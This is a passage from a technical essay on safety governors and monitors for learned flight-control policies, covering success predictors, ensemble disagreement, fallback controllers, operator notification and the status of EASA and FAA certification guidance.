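| 26 m/s | 10 m/s | 6.8 m/s | 18.5, then gradually down to 17 |

The command for 18 is safe when starting from 22 but not from 26. A filter that checks only the command would miss this difference. In the last row, the governor sends commands below 18, which are outside the trained range and whose overshoot nobody has measured. It therefore also needs to be limited to tested commands, which would stop it at 18.

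The governor can always keep the present command safely if three conditions hold. The first command must have been safe, the governor's predictions must be accurate, and those predictions must extend until the aircraft settles. The governor then always has at least one safe option.

A neural network's behavior is harder to predict accurately than a conventional controller's. A simple formula like the 20% overshoot would miss an isolated failure such as the one at 30.1°. The governor could instead run the actual network in an onboard simulation. Simulating five seconds at 50 steps per second takes 250 passes through the network, so comparing 20 possible commands takes 5,000 passes per decision. The simulation can also be wrong. A governor using the simulator for the Skywalker X8 would probably have missed the oscillations that appeared in real flight.

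A safety margin helps with prediction errors but rules out more commands. If gusts can take 1.5 metres per second off the drone's airspeed, the governor has to set a target of at least 18.5, so the operator can no longer fly at 18.

A governor can also adjust a weighting. In the earlier three-flight example, valuing a minute at 60 kg of fuel selects flight A, which burns 3.0 tonnes. If the aircraft has only 2.8 tonnes of usable fuel, the nearest value that works is just under 50 kg. The policy then flies C, which takes 20 minutes longer. A small change to the command can therefore make the outcome much worse for the operator, so it may be better to look for the nearest acceptable outcome than the nearest acceptable command. In this example, the nearest acceptable outcome is flight B, but no linear weighting selects it.

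### Predicting success from the value estimate

A goal-conditioned policy often comes with a critic that estimates how well the policy will carry out each command. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise, and no discount, the value it estimates is the probability of success. The system could refuse any command whose estimated value is too low.

Discounting makes the value harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.6 could mean the aircraft is certain to arrive in about 50 steps, or it has a 60% chance of arriving almost at once. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by training a separate network on the results of completed flights to predict success.

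When a calibrated success predictor gives commands an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. But even a well-calibrated predictor can produce many unnecessary refusals when impossible commands are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 commands are impossible, and a filter based on the predictor catches 90% of them while wrongly refusing 5% of the others. It refuses 45 impossible commands and about 48 possible ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

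The estimate is least reliable for new commands because no training flight used them. Temporal-difference learning can make this worse by passing overestimates from one step to another. The policy also learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highly, including any that it scores too highly. Further practice exposes these mistakes only within the trained range, so those outside it go uncorrected, and a calibration test on familiar commands wouldn't reveal them.

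Even when Schaul and colleagues supplied the correct values for the other rooms in their mazes, values transferred poorly to an untrained room. Values can also be wrong near a physical limit. In *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) explain that a neural network's output varies continuously with its input, so a failed state can look safe if it is close to a safe one. For the drone, 14.2 and 13.8 metres per second are nearly the same input, but in level flight the wing stalls only at the lower speed. They add a penalty based on a hand-written formula that identifies failed states. This works only for limits that engineers know in advance, such as a stall speed.

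### Disagreement among several networks

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs, which should agree where the data determines the answer and may differ elsewhere. The outputs of the three throttle networks described earlier agree at 26 metres per second, but at 30 they range from 0.36 to 0.84. A system that raises a warning when the outputs differ by more than 0.1 would accept the first command and flag the second. This approach requires engineers to train three networks instead of one and run all of them in flight.

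Agreement doesn't show that the networks are right, because they learned from the same flights. If altitude always predicted the commanded speed in training, all three might follow the altimeter and ignore the command. All three might also respond to a commanded speed of 10 by raising the nose and cutting the throttle until the plane stalls. Disagreement is therefore better at detecting unfamiliar commands than impossible ones.

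Comparing the networks' actions can also cause false alarms. If a hill has two good routes around it, one network may turn left and another right, and both will succeed. Comparing their predicted chances of success avoids this problem, although those predictions have the weaknesses of any value estimate.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues plotted the disagreement between their critics during a failed attempt to balance a pole on a cart. The disagreement was large before the failure, which they took as a sign that training had covered those states poorly. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one episode, and they don't report how often the critics disagreed when no failure followed. They suggest using disagreement as a trigger in future work.

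### Judging an extrapolation before flight

Bilinear Flow Policy provides two signals that are more specific, because it treats a new command as a known example plus a familiar difference. Jung and colleagues tested whether these signals predict errors on commands outside the trained range.

The first signal is the policy's error on familiar commands, measured on data held back from training. When researchers ranked many trained versions of Bilinear Flow Policy by this error, the 20% with the largest errors ranked, on average, about 48 percentile points worse on new commands than the 20% with the smallest. For ordinary flow matching, a lower error on familiar commands did not consistently go with a lower error on new ones. Engineers can use this signal to choose between versions of Bilinear Flow Policy, but it may not work for other networks.

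For each new situation, the second signal, residual coverage, measures how closely the situation's difference from the known example resembles differences in the training data. Jung and colleagues found larger errors in the 20% of situations with the poorest coverage than in the 20% with the best.

A command can have good coverage and still be impossible. For example, a command of 10 metres per second could be well covered for the small drone, even though its wing would stall at that speed.

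Both tests compared the policy's actions with an expert's recorded actions, without having the policy carry out the task. They show that the signals are related to error, but they don't measure what share of failed tasks a warning threshold would catch.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

If a problem appears during the flight, a simpler controller can take over and level the wings, hold a safe speed or circle. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated cart and pole and on a simulated Skydio X2 drone. Their fallback is itself a learned policy:

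1. Train a safety policy to return to a small set of balanced states and stay there. It earns 1 inside this set and 0 outside, so its value indicates how quickly it can get back.
2. Freeze the safety policy and start training a goal-conditioned policy.
3. At every step, estimate how safely the safety policy could recover. If the estimate is too low, use the safety policy's action. Otherwise, use the goal-conditioned policy's action.

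The estimate consists of many numbers that describe the range of possible returns, and the switch uses the average of the worst 10%. If 18 of 20 numbers are 0.9 and the other two are 0.3 and 0.1, the overall average is 0.83, but the worst 10% average only 0.2.

The cart made at most 27 mistakes in a training run and the drone at most 7, and some runs had none. Ordinary training with SAC and relabelling led to far more. But the cart's average success rate was only about 70%, compared with 98% for ordinary training. The drone reached almost as many targets as with ordinary training, though its results varied more between runs. The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the safety policy had been trained, so a fallback needs as much testing as the policy it protects. These results are about safety during training and don't show how well the switch would catch a bad command in operation.

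The switch also depends only on the state. If the drone is flying steadily at 22 and receives a command for 10, it is still safe, so the goal-conditioned policy starts to slow it down. The fallback eventually takes over and restores the speed, and then the policy slows the drone again. To stop this cycle, the system could cancel the command after the first takeover and wait for a new one.

The system also has to switch to the fallback early enough, or the fallback may be unable to recover. If the drone is losing 1 metre per second of speed every second and the fallback needs 1.5 seconds to stop the loss, it has to take over before the drone slows to 15.5 metres per second to stay above the stall speed of 14. Switching earlier interrupts more flights that would have recovered anyway.

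### Telling the operator

If the governor changes a command without notifying the operator, the operator may try to correct for the difference. Suppose the operator asks for 18 metres per second and the governor sends 18.5, so the drone appears to be flying too fast. The operator may assume that the policy has a steady error, like the one on the X8, and command 17.5 to compensate. When the governor later removes its restriction, the drone slows to 17.5 instead of the intended 18. An automatic guidance system could make the same mistake by increasing its correction for as long as the error lasts, so the governor needs to report its changes to both the operator and the guidance system.

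The display should therefore show both the requested command and the one being followed, why they differ, and whether the difference is temporary. "Requested 18, flying 18.5 until speed settles" would be enough in this example. A brief adjustment probably doesn't need an alarm, because operators who hear one at every large change of speed may start to ignore alarms.

Changes to a weighting need more explanation because the operator can't see them on the instruments. A message that the value of a minute has dropped from 60 kg of fuel to 49 kg sounds minor. The operator also needs to know that the flight will arrive 20 minutes later and burn a tonne less fuel.

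Whether a system should alter a command or refuse it depends on the command's purpose. If the operator commands a sharp turn to avoid another aircraft, the sharpest safe turn is much better than no turn. If the command is to reach a landing site behind a hill, the nearest reachable point might be on the wrong side of the hill. In that case, refusing is better, as long as the operator also learns what the aircraft will do instead.

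EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers part of this in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It asks for explanations that are understandable, relevant and timely, and for an indication of the system's confidence in its output. It also asks for recordings from which investigators can reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with its user. For a governed policy, the recording would need to include the command before and after the governor changes it, so that investigators can tell whether the operator, the governor or the policy caused a problem.

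### What aviation guidance asks about the input range

In its concept paper, EASA asks the manufacturer to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a learned component has to work. Each parameter has a range that can depend on another parameter's value, as the drone's permitted climb angle depends on its speed. The manufacturer then has to collect training and test data that match this domain.

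During operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain in both range and distribution. For example, a single command to turn 30° may be well within range, but a stream of commands that reverses the turn every second may be unlike anything in the data. The system should also monitor whether its outputs and its confidence in them stay within specified limits.

EASA's objectives for defining and monitoring the domain don't single out operator commands. Their accompanying examples mostly concern the surroundings and sensors, such as weather, geography and the brightness of a camera image. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, similarly list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted flying area. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of a flight envelope,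 the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly. This is closer to a command range, but it limits the aircraft's flight rather than the operator's commands. For example, a drone flying at 22 metres per second is well inside its envelope when the command for 10 arrives.

A command is still one of the policy's inputs, so the monitoring objective appears to cover it. If so, the drone's manufacturer would have to declare which speeds and climb angles the policy accepts, in which combinations and from which flight states. EASA could make this interpretation explicit by naming commands as parameters of the domain.

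Most of the policies described here fall outside this guidance because the second issue excludes reinforcement learning. A policy that learned only by imitation might qualify. EASA (2026) has since published a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, and it accepted comments until 12 August. Binding rules are further away. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules or publish a second proposal, which will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation.

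Adding a governor may not make approval of the policy much easier. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA doesn't relax the requirements for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. They also report that EASA will at first exclude learned components from the two most safety-critical categories, which could rule out a policy that moves the control surfaces directly.

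The US Federal Aviation Administration works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case involving a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins had to describe the network's operational design domain, but the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the network is very different from a policy that flies the aircraft.

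The industry standard is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of 30 June 2027. For now, manufacturers have no published version to consult on whether the declared range must include operator commands.
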